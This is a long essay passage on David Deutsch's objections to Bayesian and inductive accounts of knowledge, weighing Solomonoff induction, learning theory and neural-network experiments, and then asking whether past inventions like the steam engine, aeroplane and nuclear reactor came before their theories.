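In an interview with Walker, *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch said he accepts Bayes' theorem and doesn't object to people using it to reason about coincidences. For example, someone whose milkman was born in the same small village should work out how likely that is, given where milkmen usually come from, before suspecting a stalker. Deutsch objects to what he calls Bayesian epistemology, the view that knowledge grows when people raise their degree of belief in true theories and lower it in false ones.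 He thinks this view is the currently popular form of induction, and that theories don't have probabilities.

He relies partly on a proof that Popper and the philosopher David Miller published in the 1980s. A throw of a die shows how it works. Let the hypothesis be "the die shows six" and the evidence "the number is even". The evidence raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3, which looks like support. But Popper and Miller split the hypothesis into two parts:

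- "The number is even." The evidence implies this, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 1.
- "If the number is even, it is six." This is true of a six and of every odd number, so its probability starts at 4/6. After the evidence it is 1/3.

The two parts together are equivalent to "the die shows six". The part that follows from the evidence went up, and the part that doesn't went down. Popper and Miller proved that this happens in general. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, the probability of "if e, then h" changes by

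−(1 − P(h | e)) × (1 − P(e)),

which is never positive. They concluded that evidence never supports the part of a theory that goes beyond it.

The algebra is correct, but critics dispute whether "if e, then h" correctly identifies what goes beyond the evidence. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. If the first toss comes up heads, the probability of heads on the second rises from 1/2 to 1. Most people would say that a claim about the second toss goes beyond the first. But under Popper and Miller's division, the whole rise belongs to the claim "at least one of the two tosses is heads", which the first toss implies. Deutsch could reply that the prediction follows deductively from the first toss and the assumption that both sides match, which somebody had to guess. That describes the case fairly, but people can still use probabilities to predict the second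 toss.

The proof therefore supports Deutsch's position less than his point about missing hypotheses does. He told Walker that a person forecasting energy production in 1900 would not have included nuclear power, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and nobody knew it could be a source of energy. To give nuclear power a sensible probability, the forecaster would have needed knowledge that didn't yet exist. Walker brought up the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, where you can consider every possibility before acting, and large worlds, where you must deal with possibilities as they arise. Savage thought Bayesian decision theory made sense only in small worlds.

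Deutsch took his example of good reasoning from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. The novel's argument is that icebergs come from glaciers, glaciers form on land, and the far south has many more icebergs than the far north, so there must be a southern continent. Deutsch sees no induction here, because the conclusion doesn't rest on explorers having found continents everywhere else. A Bayesian could restate the argument in probabilities, because plentiful icebergs are more likely if the land exists. But somebody has to think of an unseen continent as the source of the ice before the calculation can begin.

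### Giving every program a weight

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way round the problem of missing hypotheses in the early 1960s. His method, Solomonoff induction, doesn't wait for anyone to think of a hypothesis. It starts with every program that a general-purpose computer could run. The forecaster keeps the programs whose output begins with the data so far, and gives each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a sequence x is then the sum of these weights:

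M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

(The programs are coded so that none is the beginning of another, which keeps their weights from adding up to more than 1.) To predict the next symbol, the forecaster needs only the probabilities of whole sequences. As *Solomonoff's Treasure* points out, the probability of a particular next symbol is the probability of the sequence with that symbol added, divided by the probability of the sequence so far.

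We can try this on the years from 1953 to 1999. The program lengths below are illustrative, but storing 47 arbitrary pairs of digits does take about 312 bits.

| Program | Length | Weight compared with counting | Output for 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up by one each year | 30 bits | 1 | 2000 |
| Go up by one, but return to 1900 after 1999 | 45 bits | 1/32,768 | 1900 |
| Print "19", then the next pair from a stored list | 332 bits | less than 1 in 10⁹⁰ | "19" and something |

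If these are the only programs considered, the forecaster gives the year 2000 a probability of about 99.997 per cent. The program that returns to 1900 fits the data equally well but is 15 bits longer, so the method gives more weight to plain counting. Every hypothesis that a program can express starts with a probability above zero, including a revolution that restarts the calendar.

If the forecaster sees only the first two digits of the year, it will confidently expect "19" in 2000, because it gives more weight to shorter programs. "Print 19 for ever" might take 20 bits, and "print the first two digits of a running count" might take 35. The forecaster will therefore make Deutsch's supposed mistake, though a person who had seen only 19s would probably make it too.

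Solomonoff proved that errors like this have a limit. Suppose the data are a sequence of 0s and 1s from some process that a program could simulate, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. At each step, take the difference between the forecaster's probability for the next symbol and the true probability, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over all future time, is at most

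(ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35 K.

For a 30-bit process the total is at most 10.4, so the forecaster can be wrong by 0.5 or more at most 41 times, however long the sequence runs. The theorem doesn't determine when those errors will occur, so a bad miss on 1 January 2000 is compatible with it. Still, this is much more than Hume's critics usually offer. The theorem assumes only that some program could simulate the process, and everyone who accepts computational universality should believe this about the physical world.

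No computer can carry out the method exactly, because the forecaster would have to know, for every program, whether it will ever print the data, and Turing's result about programs that never stop rules this out. Programmers can approximate the method by limiting the length and running time of the programs, but there are about a billion strings of 30 bits and about 10³⁰ of 100 bits. A program that captured an explanation of dark matter could be much longer, so the objection that blind search is hopelessly slow still applies.

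The weights also depend on the computer language. Translating between two languages changes the length of any program by at most the fixed length of the translator. This stops mattering with enough data, but it can matter enormously when data is limited, because a difference of 100 bits changes the weights by a factor of 10³⁰. In a language with a built-in command for two-digit years, the program that returns to 1900 could be shorter than the one that counts. The preference for plain counting would then come from the person who chose the language. An essay in Glass Bead makes a similar objection to formal versions of Occam's razor, the maxim that we should prefer simpler hypotheses. It argues that they don't escape the problem of induction, and that they add arbitrariness and shortages of computing power to it.

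Deutsch's deepest objection would remain even if someone solved these problems. The 30-bit counting program does not represent people, laws or printers. Someone who understands calendars knows that people invented them and can change them, and can work out what might lead a government to do so. A supporter of Solomonoff could reply that if the data included newspapers and history books as well as dates, the shortest programs might have to represent governments. But the forecaster adds up the weights of all the programs that fit the data, without choosing among them. If one program calculates sunrise from a turning Earth and another from a turning sky, but they print the same times, both add weight to the same prediction.

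### Is a short theory hard to vary?

Deutsch judges a theory by how hard it is to vary, not by how simple it is. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, examined how this criterion relates to the measures that AI researchers use, and found that Occam's razor came closest. A theory with many adjustable numbers is easy to vary, because anyone can change the numbers to fit new facts. But Deutsch denies that a simple theory is always hard to vary. The Greek myth that the goddess Demeter's sadness causes the seasons is simple, but another god could replace her without making the explanation any worse.

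This objection works better against short sentences than against short programs. A program can't print a record of winter temperatures just by containing the word "Demeter". It would also have to list every temperature, which would make it long. A program based on the Earth's tilt could compute the pattern of the seasons in both hemispheres from a few numbers and some geometry. In this case, the explanation that is harder to vary would also yield the shorter program.

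Elton distinguishes two kinds of variability and proposes ways to measure both. Internal variability is how far we can change a theory while keeping its predictions the same, as when we swap one god for another. External variability is how much we would have to change a theory to fit new data. A trained neural network has high internal variability. If one layer has a thousand units, an engineer can rearrange them, along with their connections, in more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways without changing the network's output. These rearrangements are only different ways of writing the same calculation, much as a proof stays the same if we rename its variables. They therefore don't show that the network is a terrible explanation, though they seem to by Deutsch's standard.

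Elton also cites Chollet's argument that Occam's razor can hurt prediction in new situations. A model that is as simple as possible for its training data leaves out everything it didn't need to fit that data, including what it may need later. An example is the learner that sees only first digits and settles on "always 19".

### Hypotheses that could have failed

A second reply to Deutsch comes from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule learned from examples will work on new ones. In 2009 the philosopher David Corfield and the machine-learning researchers Bernhard Schölkopf and Vladimir Vapnik, who helped create the theory, compared it with Popper's philosophy. The theory favours sets of hypotheses that the data could have refuted, which sounds very like Popper's view.

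Popper measured this by the smallest number of observations that could refute a hypothesis. Three points determine a circle, so a fourth observation can refute the hypothesis that a planet moves in a circle. Five points determine an ellipse, so refuting the hypothesis that it moves in an ellipse takes at least six observations. Popper therefore regarded the circle hypothesis as easier to refute, and preferred it for as long as it survived.

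Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis measured a set of hypotheses by what is now called its VC dimension. Suppose we place some points on a sheet of paper, colour each one red or blue, and try to draw a straight line that separates the red points from the blue ones.

- **Three points.** There are 2³ = 8 ways to colour them. If the points form a triangle, a line can separate the colours in all eight cases.
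- **Four points.** There are 16 ways to colour them. If the points are the corners of a square, a line works for 14. It fails when one diagonal pair is red and the other blue. Moving the points doesn't help, because every arrangement of four has at least one colouring that no line can separate.

The VC dimension of a set of hypotheses is the largest number of points for which some arrangement lets the hypotheses fit every two-colouring. For straight lines in a plane, it is 3. Some line will fit three points whatever their colours, but fitting ten thousand is impressive because lines can fit almost none of the possible colourings of that many points.

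The theory turns this into a guarantee. Let h be the VC dimension and n the number of examples. With a probability of at least 95 per cent, the error rate on new cases exceeds the error rate on the examples by no more than

√( [h × (ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln 80] / n ).

For straight lines and 10,000 examples, the limit is about 6 percentage points. If h is also 10,000, the limit is more than 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. A set of hypotheses that can fit anything is like the astrological forecasts Popper criticised, which were vague enough to survive whatever happened.

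The resemblance has limits, though. Popper tied a curve's simplicity to having few adjustable numbers, but a rule with only one can have infinite VC dimension. One such rule colours each point x on a line by whether sin(ωx) is above or below zero. Its only adjustable number is ω, yet a fast enough wave can fit any colouring of suitably placed points. Popper also denied that any method can guarantee success on new cases, even with a stated probability.

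The guarantee assumes that new cases come at random from the same source as the examples. A rule learned from random days in the twentieth century, for example, has a guarantee only for other days in that century. Elton uses "generalisation" for success on cases from the same source and "extrapolation" for success on cases from outside it. In one of his own projects, a system trained on explosives and propellants predicted that a sugar molecule would be highly explosive. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, contrasts such failures with general relativity, which implied the existence of black holes before anyone had observed one.

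The classical formula also fails to explain today's networks. Many have enough parameters to fit any labelling of their training examples, so the formula gives no guarantee that they will do well on new cases, yet they do. Elton notes that beyond a certain size, adding parameters often improves performance on new cases. A low VC dimension therefore can't be the reason large networks work. Learning theory makes precise part of what Popper said about judging hypotheses. Like Popper's account, it doesn't explain how to produce them, and an engineer has to choose the set of hypotheses before the data come in.

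### A network that proposes rules and rejects them

Norelli, Mariani and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory Learning*, tried to build a machine that generates its own hypotheses. They cite Popper and Deutsch and call their design a Critical Rationalist Network, after Popper's name for his philosophy. To test it, they invented a small world called Odeen, in which a structure is a row of six positions. Each position is empty or holds a square, a pyramid pointing up or a pyramid pointing down, in red or blue. That makes 7⁶ = 117,649 possible structures. A secret rule, such as "at least one square at the right of a red pyramid", determines whether each structure gets a green or red tag. Odeen's grammar allows about 25,000 rules.

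The design has two neural networks. The conjecture generator reads 32 tagged structures and writes a rule that might account for them. The interpreter reads a rule and a structure, and works out whether the structure obeys the rule. The researchers trained both on 1,438 rules, each with 1,000 tagged structures, and didn't tell the networks what the words in the rules meant. When the system meets a new rule, it works like this:

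1. The generator reads the 32 tagged structures and writes 300 candidate rules.
2. The interpreter uses each candidate to tag the same 32 structures.
3. The system keeps the candidate that gets the most tags right.
4. The interpreter applies that candidate to structures the system hasn't seen.

For comparison, the team trained two networks of similar size end to end, so that a single calculation led from the 32 examples to the tag for a new structure. One of these networks also had to write out a rule. The team then tested all three systems on 1,132 new rules, with 1,176 new structures to tag for each. It counted a rule as found if a system's tags were closer to the right rule's tags than to any other rule's.

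| System | New rules found | Tags correct | Written rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes and rejects rules | 77.7% | 98.0% | 73.7% |
| End to end, also writes a rule | 22.5% | 90.5% | 3.5% |
| End to end | 15.6% | 89.8% | no rule written |

The end-to-end networks got about nine in ten tags right but usually failed to identify the rule behind them. The network that wrote out a rule hardly ever produced the correct one, and nothing in its design made its tags agree with the rule it wrote. The Critical Rationalist Network uses its chosen rule to produce the tags, so its tags agree with that rule.

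The team also kept the phrase "exactly two" out of the training rules, which included "at least two", "at most two" and "exactly one". The proposing system found 40 per cent of the 72 test rules that used the new phrase. One end-to-end network found 4 per cent and the other found none. In a stricter version, closer to Popper's idea of refutation, the system rejected every candidate that got any of the 32 tags wrong. It found 861 of the 1,132 rules and reported no answer for the other 271.

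This is good evidence that separating guesses from tests helps, at least in a small world. It is also evidence against the broadest form of Deutsch's claim. Norelli and colleagues trained the conjecture generator in the usual way, by adjusting parameters to fit examples, and it then produced correct rules that were in none of those examples. But the system needed many examples of other people's explanations. When the team cut the training rules from 1,438 to 500, the proportion of new rules the system found fell from 77.7 to 31.9 per cent.

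Guessing the right rule is also much easier in Odeen than in nature. Odeen's designers guaranteed that the language could express the answer and that only one rule fitted the 32 examples, so a computer could find it by trying all 25,000 rules. Newton had no finite list of candidate laws that was guaranteed to include the law of gravity.

### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very well. Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that also governs falling objects and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict planets' positions as Kepler did had also learned something like Newton's law.

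A transformer about the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned to predict the next positions of simulated planets orbiting many different suns. It trained on sequences of 1,000 observations, and its predictions were accurate even for solar systems that weren't in its training data. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), the training used 20 billion tokens and took days on eight high-end processors.

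Next, Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further on a new task, predicting the force on a planet at each point of its path. A small amount of data is consistent with many answers for the remaining points, so a learner's predictions there depend on what it already assumes. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance from the sun, and a learner that had already found this law would need only a few examples. The network predicted the forces poorly. When the team used software to search for a formula that fitted its predictions, the formulas it found did not resemble Newton's and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network seemed to have learned separate tricks for different cases.

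The team found a similar pattern in the board game Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. They assigned a 0 or a 1 to each position at random, gave a trained network a few examples, and repeated this with many different assignments. A network that keeps track of the board should give the same answer for sequences that end in the same position. The networks tended instead to treat different positions as alike when those positions allowed the same next moves. They were originally trained only to predict legal moves, which doesn't require telling such positions apart.

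These results are a serious problem for the argument that good prediction forces a network to discover the underlying explanation, but they don't show that no network could discover it. Liu and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure. The original network had sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, it represented neighbouring bins as no more related than bins on opposite sides of the solar system. Training only partly fixed this. When Liu's team tried to recover the true coordinates from the network's representation of the bins, the fit was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A network that represents positions this poorly can't measure distances reliably, and the force in Newton's law of gravity depends on distance.

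Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training so that small errors would matter less, and limited how many past positions it could use. With many past positions, the network fitted an ellipse to the path and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done. With only a few, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces.

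The short view works because Newton's law is local in time. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(next) = 2 r(now) − r(before) − GM r(now) Δt² / |r(now)|³,

where r is the planet's position measured from the sun and GM is the strength of the sun's gravity. The current position and the one before it are enough. Two points don't determine an ellipse, even if we know where the sun is, so a network that sees very little of the path has to find another method.

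An engineer can find this encouraging because three fairly general changes, none of which involved gravity, were enough to get the network to learn forces instead of fitting curves. Deutsch could point out that Liu and colleagues already knew Newton's law. They knew that only the recent past matters, which nobody could have told them before Newton, and they knew what to look for inside the network. Sutton would probably add that they had built into the network part of what they wanted it to discover.

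The experiment shows that a network trained on the same motion can learn either Kepler's approach or Newton's, depending on a restriction the engineers chose. That agrees with Popper's view that data don't contain their own explanation. But a researcher or a program could also vary such restrictions by trial and error and keep the ones that led to better results on new problems, without anyone needing to know the law in advance.

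### Turning Popper into a design programme

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, argues that present systems can't make the necessary kind of change for themselves. Thomas thinks a lack of theory is holding AGI back, not a lack of data or scale, and tries to turn Popper's and Deutsch's ideas into something an engineer could use. Thomas defines intelligence as how efficiently a system creates explanatory knowledge, and an AGI as a non-biological system that can create and improve such knowledge without limit.

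Thomas compares an LLM to a pocket calculator. When engineers choose the network's layout, its set of tokens and the maximum length of its input, they fix the set of probability distributions it could ever produce. Training changes which of these distributions the network produces but never enlarges the set, and neither does giving the network more time to reason. Thomas calls an error unreachable if no setting of the parameters would let the system represent it. An AGI would have to expand its own set of hypotheses, for example by introducing a new variable or mechanism, so that it could find and correct errors that were previously unreachable.

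The argument depends on what counts as a hypothesis. The set of distributions over text that an LLM can produce is fixed, but so is the set of marks a person can make on paper, and people have written entirely new theories on paper. A model could in principle write down a theory with a variable nobody had used before, along with a program to test it. The theory would be new even though the model's architecture hadn't changed. Thomas has a stronger argument about what happens afterwards, because a model without continual learning wouldn't retain the theory.

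Thomas proposes a research programme called Causal Mechanics, in which changing the set of hypotheses is a basic operation. One of its principles, which follows Pearl's treatment of interventions, is that a system should represent the world as separate mechanisms so that it can change one without changing the others. Thomas also argues against the idea that large models will all converge on one true picture of reality through observation alone, using Pearl's result that different worlds can look the same until somebody intervenes.

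Thomas's paper contributes definitions, principles and proposed diagnostic checks, and it makes the theory-first view more precise than Deutsch's essays do. It doesn't supply the missing explanatory theory of AGI. Thomas writes that this isn't the goal, and leaves the approach to modelling for a second part. The paper's claim that a system needs to expand its own hypotheses is plausible, but it only outlines such a system and doesn't build one. Norelli and colleagues have built a working system, but it can't add a word to its language.

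### What the two sides mean by an explanation

Popperians and their critics disagree less about how to judge hypotheses than their slogans suggest. Solomonoff prefers short programs, learning theorists prefer sets of hypotheses that could have failed to fit the data, and Deutsch prefers explanations that are hard to vary. All three standards count against a theory that can adapt to any observation. Such standards can conflict. Popper favored theories with few adjustable numbers, but sine waves with only one, the frequency, can separate arbitrarily many suitably chosen points into two groups in every possible way, so learning theorists count them as extremely flexible. Mathematicians can study these conflicts without first settling what knowledge is.

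A larger gap concerns where hypotheses come from. Solomonoff assumes a list that already contains all of them, but this doesn't explain how to come up with one, just as a list of all possible strings of letters contains next year's best novel but doesn't help anyone write it. Popper offered no method of guessing hypotheses either, and Norelli and colleagues supplied one by training a network on examples.

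Deutsch could say that their network only recombined familiar words, whereas science needs new concepts. But the line between the two is hard to draw. "A tilted globe that turns once a day" combines familiar words, yet it explains the seasons and the midnight sun. Newton's idea that the same force acts on the Moon and on a falling stone also combined familiar words, but he had to give "force" a more exact meaning. Neither experiment tested whether a trained system can change its concepts in this way.

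The two sides disagree most about what counts as an explanation. Vafa and colleagues treat Kepler's ellipses as the predictive pattern and Newton's law as the deeper understanding, whereas Habaraduwa treats Kepler's account as the explanation and contrasts it with the work of the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. In 1801 astronomers lost sight of the asteroid Ceres after 22 observations, and Gauss predicted where it would reappear by fitting an orbit with six adjustable numbers. An engineer might conclude that explanation and prediction differ only in degree, and that an explanation is just a model that works across a wider range of cases. Elton adopts something like this view for practical purposes, treating both theories and predictive models as functions from observations to predictions.

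Deutsch can't accept that definition. He thinks the correct version of quantum theory describes many parallel universes, and he told Walker that he once visited Popper to persuade him of this. Physicists with other interpretations predict the same results for every experiment carried out so far. Deutsch thinks only his version explains those results, so for him explaining them must take more than predicting them. A learner scored only on those predictions would have no reason to prefer one account over another.

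If Deutsch is right, better prediction alone can't produce the explanations he is looking for. But he hasn't specified what a program would need to make claims about reality rather than only about observations, so nobody can yet build such a program or check whether an existing one has what it needs. Norelli and colleagues addressed the narrower question of how a machine could come up with good guesses. They trained a network to do this in Odeen without a theory of how guessing works, though they built in by hand a theory from Popper of how to judge the guesses.

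## Whether inventions have come before their theories

Inventors have often had a theory of only part of what they were building, as Norelli and colleagues did. In the AGI dispute, supporters of the engineering-first view cite the steam engine and the aeroplane, while supporters of the theory-first view can cite radio and the nuclear reactor.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper he had written ten years earlier with Ben Recht. His speech caused controversy with the line "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He was complaining that researchers relied more and more on tricks that worked well but hardly anyone understood.

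Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied at once in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the word "alchemy" insulting and the message wrong. He wrote that engineering artefacts have "almost always" preceded their theories, and listed the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He argued that theorists prefer simple phenomena and won't study a complicated one until it matters in practice. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because a demand for guarantees had already led researchers to abandon neural networks for over ten years, although the networks worked. He compared the complaint to "criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz", and told Rahimi to work on the theory himself if he was unhappy with it.

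Rahimi answered in *Response to Yann LeCun* that mathematics for its own sake wouldn't help. He wanted simple experiments and theorems that would let people with a gift for building networks pass on what they knew, and he agreed that "alchemical approaches are important". In 2018 he and several colleagues made more specific proposals, which Live Science covered in *Google AI Expert*. They wanted researchers to remove the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see which it needed, and to run basic sanity tests on its results.

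So Rahimi didn't want anyone to stop building until the theory was ready, and his view gives Deutsch little support. LeCun's list is more relevant to AGI, but it pairs each machine with a theory that came later, and most machines depend on several theories. Radio, for example, came before information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, but after the theory of radio waves. To use these cases as evidence, we need to know what the inventors already understood.

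### What Newcomen knew

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, who sold iron goods in Dartmouth, set up a steam engine near Birmingham to pump water out of a mine. A boiler filled a cylinder with steam, and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. The atmosphere then pushed a piston down into the cylinder, which pulled down one end of a pivoted beam and lifted the pump rod at the other end.

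The engine's power can be calculated from air pressure, without a theory of heat, using the measurements in the historian Ferguson's *The Origins of the Steam Engine*. The piston was 21 inches across, so its area was about 346 square inches. The vacuum created a pressure difference of about half an atmosphere, or 7.3 pounds per square inch, so the force on the piston was about 2,500 pounds. At 14 strokes a minute, each just over six feet long, the engine produced roughly six horsepower.

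People learned that air exerts pressure only in the 1640s, when Evangelista Torricelli invented the barometer. Otto von Guericke later used air pressure to lift heavy weights, and in 1690 Denis Papin published a design for a piston driven by condensing steam. Ferguson calls this work "an indispensable prerequisite" of Newcomen's engine, and Deutsch also uses the word "prerequisite" for the philosophy he thinks AGI needs. But no record survives of where Newcomen got his ideas. Papin cooled the cylinder from outside, whereas Newcomen sprayed water into it, which allowed 12 or 14 strokes a minute instead of three or four. According to one contemporary, Newcomen discovered this by accident, when cooling water leaked into the cylinder and the piston came down hard enough to break its chain.

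The historian Anton Howes used to say that the steam engine depended on scientific experiments with the vacuum, but he now doubts that they were necessary. In *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier*, he describes a fountain design that Salomon de Caus published in 1615, almost three decades before Torricelli's work. The sun heats copper vessels and drives water out of them, and when the vessels cool at night, they draw more water up from a cistern. De Caus thought this happened because nature abhors a vacuum. Thomas Savery's steam pump of the 1690s used much the same principle, and Howes finds it plausible that someone could have developed an engine like Newcomen's from Savery's, even without the vacuum experiments.

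Although De Caus's fountain would have worked despite his false theory, the theory would have misled him about draining a mine. It held that nature does not allow a vacuum, which implies that suction can lift water to any height. But the atmosphere can support a column of water only about 10.3 metres high, because a column of that height presses down as hard as the air does. Howes puts the practical limit for Savery's pump at under 9 metres. An inventor with the wrong theory could build the machine but would have had to discover the limit by trial and error.

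After 1712 engineers improved the engine with little help from science. They had a good score to work with, the weight of water an engine could raise one foot for each bushel of coal. John Smeaton roughly doubled it by methodical experiments with the proportions of the parts. James Watt, who patented a separate condenser in 1769, at least doubled it again. Sadi Carnot asked in 1824 how far such improvement could go. In modern terms, his answer was that no engine can turn more than

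1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, the limit is about 19 per cent. Newcomen's engines had managed about half of one per cent. The formula also showed engineers that hotter steam would raise the limit. Carnot himself still believed that heat was an indestructible fluid, and Ferguson dates a clear understanding of the engine to around 1860.

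### Vaccination and flight

In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner scratched matter from a milkmaid's cowpox sore into the arm of an eight-year-old boy. Some weeks later he inoculated the boy with smallpox, and the boy stayed well. Louis Pasteur, Robert Koch and others didn't establish the germ theory of disease until the second half of the nineteenth century.

Jenner had a theory of sorts. Doctors already knew that nobody caught smallpox twice, and they deliberately gave people mild cases to protect them. Farm workers said that cowpox gave protection too. Jenner guessed that the two diseases were related, and he could test this severely by inoculating people with smallpox after they had been given cowpox. But he couldn't explain why it worked in a way that would apply to other diseases. Nobody made a vaccine against a second disease in the laboratory for more than eighty years, until Pasteur,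 working with germ theory, produced vaccines for chicken cholera, anthrax and rabies in about six years. Jenner could also rely on the patient's immune system to produce the immunity, while the builder of an AGI has to supply the part that thinks.

The Wright brothers knew more than the popular story suggests. They calculated lift in pounds with a formula that earlier experimenters had used:

L = k × S × V² × C

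S is the wing's area in square feet, V is the airspeed in miles per hour, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for air pressure. Engineers had long used 0.005 for k and named the figure after Smeaton, who also improved Newcomen's engine. But in 1901 the Wright brothers' glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. From their own flights they worked out that k was about 0.0033. For a wing of 300 square feet in a 25-mile-an-hour wind, with C at 0.5, the correction reduces the calculated lift from about 470 pounds to about 310.

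They then built a wooden wind tunnel six feet long and tested up to 200 small wings to get their own values for C. They flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. The modern theory explains lift by circulation, a measure of how strongly air flows around the wing. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Zhukovsky worked out its central formula between 1902 and 1906, and Ludwig Prandtl extended it to wings of finite length by 1918. The Wrights used none of this theory. They knew from the old formula that they needed C, and they measured it because they couldn't derive it.

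### Radio, the reactor and the computer

James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism implied in 1865 that electromagnetic waves should exist and travel at a speed of 1/√(μ₀ε₀), where both constants come from laboratory measurements on magnets and electric charges. The result is about 300,000 kilometres a second, the speed of light. Heinrich Hertz set out to test the theory and produced such waves in the late 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi began turning Hertz's apparatus into a telegraph in the mid-1890s.

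In 1879 David Hughes stumbled on radio without using Maxwell's theory. He noticed that a simple detector responded to electric sparks some distance away, and he walked down a London street listening to the signals. When he showed this to leading scientists, they told him it was ordinary electrical induction, and he was so discouraged that he didn't publish. He had a working radio link but could not convince anyone, perhaps including himself, that it was something new. In 1901 Marconi reported receiving a radio signal across the Atlantic, though radio waves were supposed to travel in straight lines and so not reach the other side. Only afterwards did physicists work out that a layer of the upper atmosphere reflects them.

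The nuclear reactor is a much stronger case for theory, because it is hard to imagine anyone building one by trial and error. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons yields barium, and within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus had split. Less than four years after the discovery of fission, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor, a pile of more than 300 tonnes of graphite with some 45 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide.

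Fermi's team did improve their design step by step, but they needed the theory to see the steps. They used a number, k, for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. (It has nothing to do with the Wrights' k.) If none escape, one neutron leads in the end to

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons altogether. At a k of 0.87, which was Fermi's estimate from his first large test in 1941, the total is about 8, and at 0.99 it is 100. At 1 or above, it grows without limit. A pile just short of that point produces no useful power, so an ordinary observer would call it a failure. Fermi could see that he was 0.13 short, and he then looked for purer materials and a better arrangement to make up the difference.

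The computer is the most mixed case. In 1936 Turing described a universal machine that could carry out any calculation, given instructions on the same tape as its data. The Manchester "Baby" ran the first program from electronic memory in 1948. John von Neumann, who wrote the most influential design for such machines in 1945, knew Turing's paper, but historians disagree about how much the engineers drew on it. Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose mechanical computer a century before Turing's paper, and Konrad Zuse built a programmable one in 1941, apparently without reading Turing.

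Turing's paper is nevertheless the closest precedent for what Deutsch wants. Turing analysed the concept of calculation by asking what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper. He reduced it to reading, writing and changing one's state of mind according to rules, and this analysis turned out to describe a machine.

### How far the theory of deep learning has come

Deep learning still mostly lacks the theory that Rahimi said was missing in 2017. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) is optimistic, yet it calls present understanding "primitive". It says that engineers still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) also says that theory lags behind practice and gives designers limited guidance. The monograph *From Approximation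 to Emergence* (2026) presents several partly overlapping research programmes instead of a single theory. Some deal with what networks can represent, others with why training succeeds or why trained networks work on new data.

There has been progress on narrower questions, including one about the learning rate, η, which sets how large an adjustment each training step makes. Suppose a network has one parameter, at a distance x from its best value, and the loss is (s/2)x², where s is the sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηs. If η is 0.1 and s is 10, the parameter reaches its best value in one step. If s is 25, the factor is −1.5, so the parameter overshoots and ends up 1.5 times as far away on the other side. Training should therefore break down once s exceeds 2/η, which is 20 when η is 0.1.

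In 2021 researchers found that when networks train on all their data at every step, the sharpness tends to climb to about 2/η and stay there while the loss keeps falling. Theorists have since explained much of why it stays there. When the parameters begin to swing back and forth, the swings push the network towards flatter regions, which reduces the sharpness. But Simon and colleagues say nobody has a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness climbs in realistic networks. Nobody can reliably calculate the exponent of a scaling law from the data and the network's design, either.

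Simon and colleagues compare such regularities to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists found by measurement and explained later. They also cite steam engines and aeroplanes, as LeCun did. AI researchers have an advantage over Newcomen because they can record every parameter at every step of training, so Simon and colleagues think the obstacle is complexity, not hidden causes.

The proposed theory, called learning mechanics, would still not be the one Deutsch is asking for. It is meant to predict things like the loss and the course of training. A complete version might let an engineer calculate how much text to buy and how large to make the learning rate without defining what an explanation is.

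### Whether builders can see partial success

Newcomen could judge an engine by how much water it raised, and the Wrights could compare one glider with the next. In both cases a poor version did a little of what a good one would do, and people could improve it without knowing why it worked. Hughes had no comparable way to learn from his success, and Fermi could measure his near-failures only because he had the theory. Whether people could judge their progress without a theory seems to explain these cases better than any rule about whether theory or practice comes first.

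Cryptography is an awkward example for engineers who want to build before they have a theory. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post about Rahimi's speech, compares the cryptography that preceded Shannon and the inventors of public-key methods to alchemy. Designers who can't break their own cipher can't tell from that whether someone else could. The Vigenère cipher was reputed to be unbreakable for about three centuries, until Friedrich Kasiski published a general way of breaking it in 1863. Its users had no measure that would have warned them as the cipher came closer to being broken.

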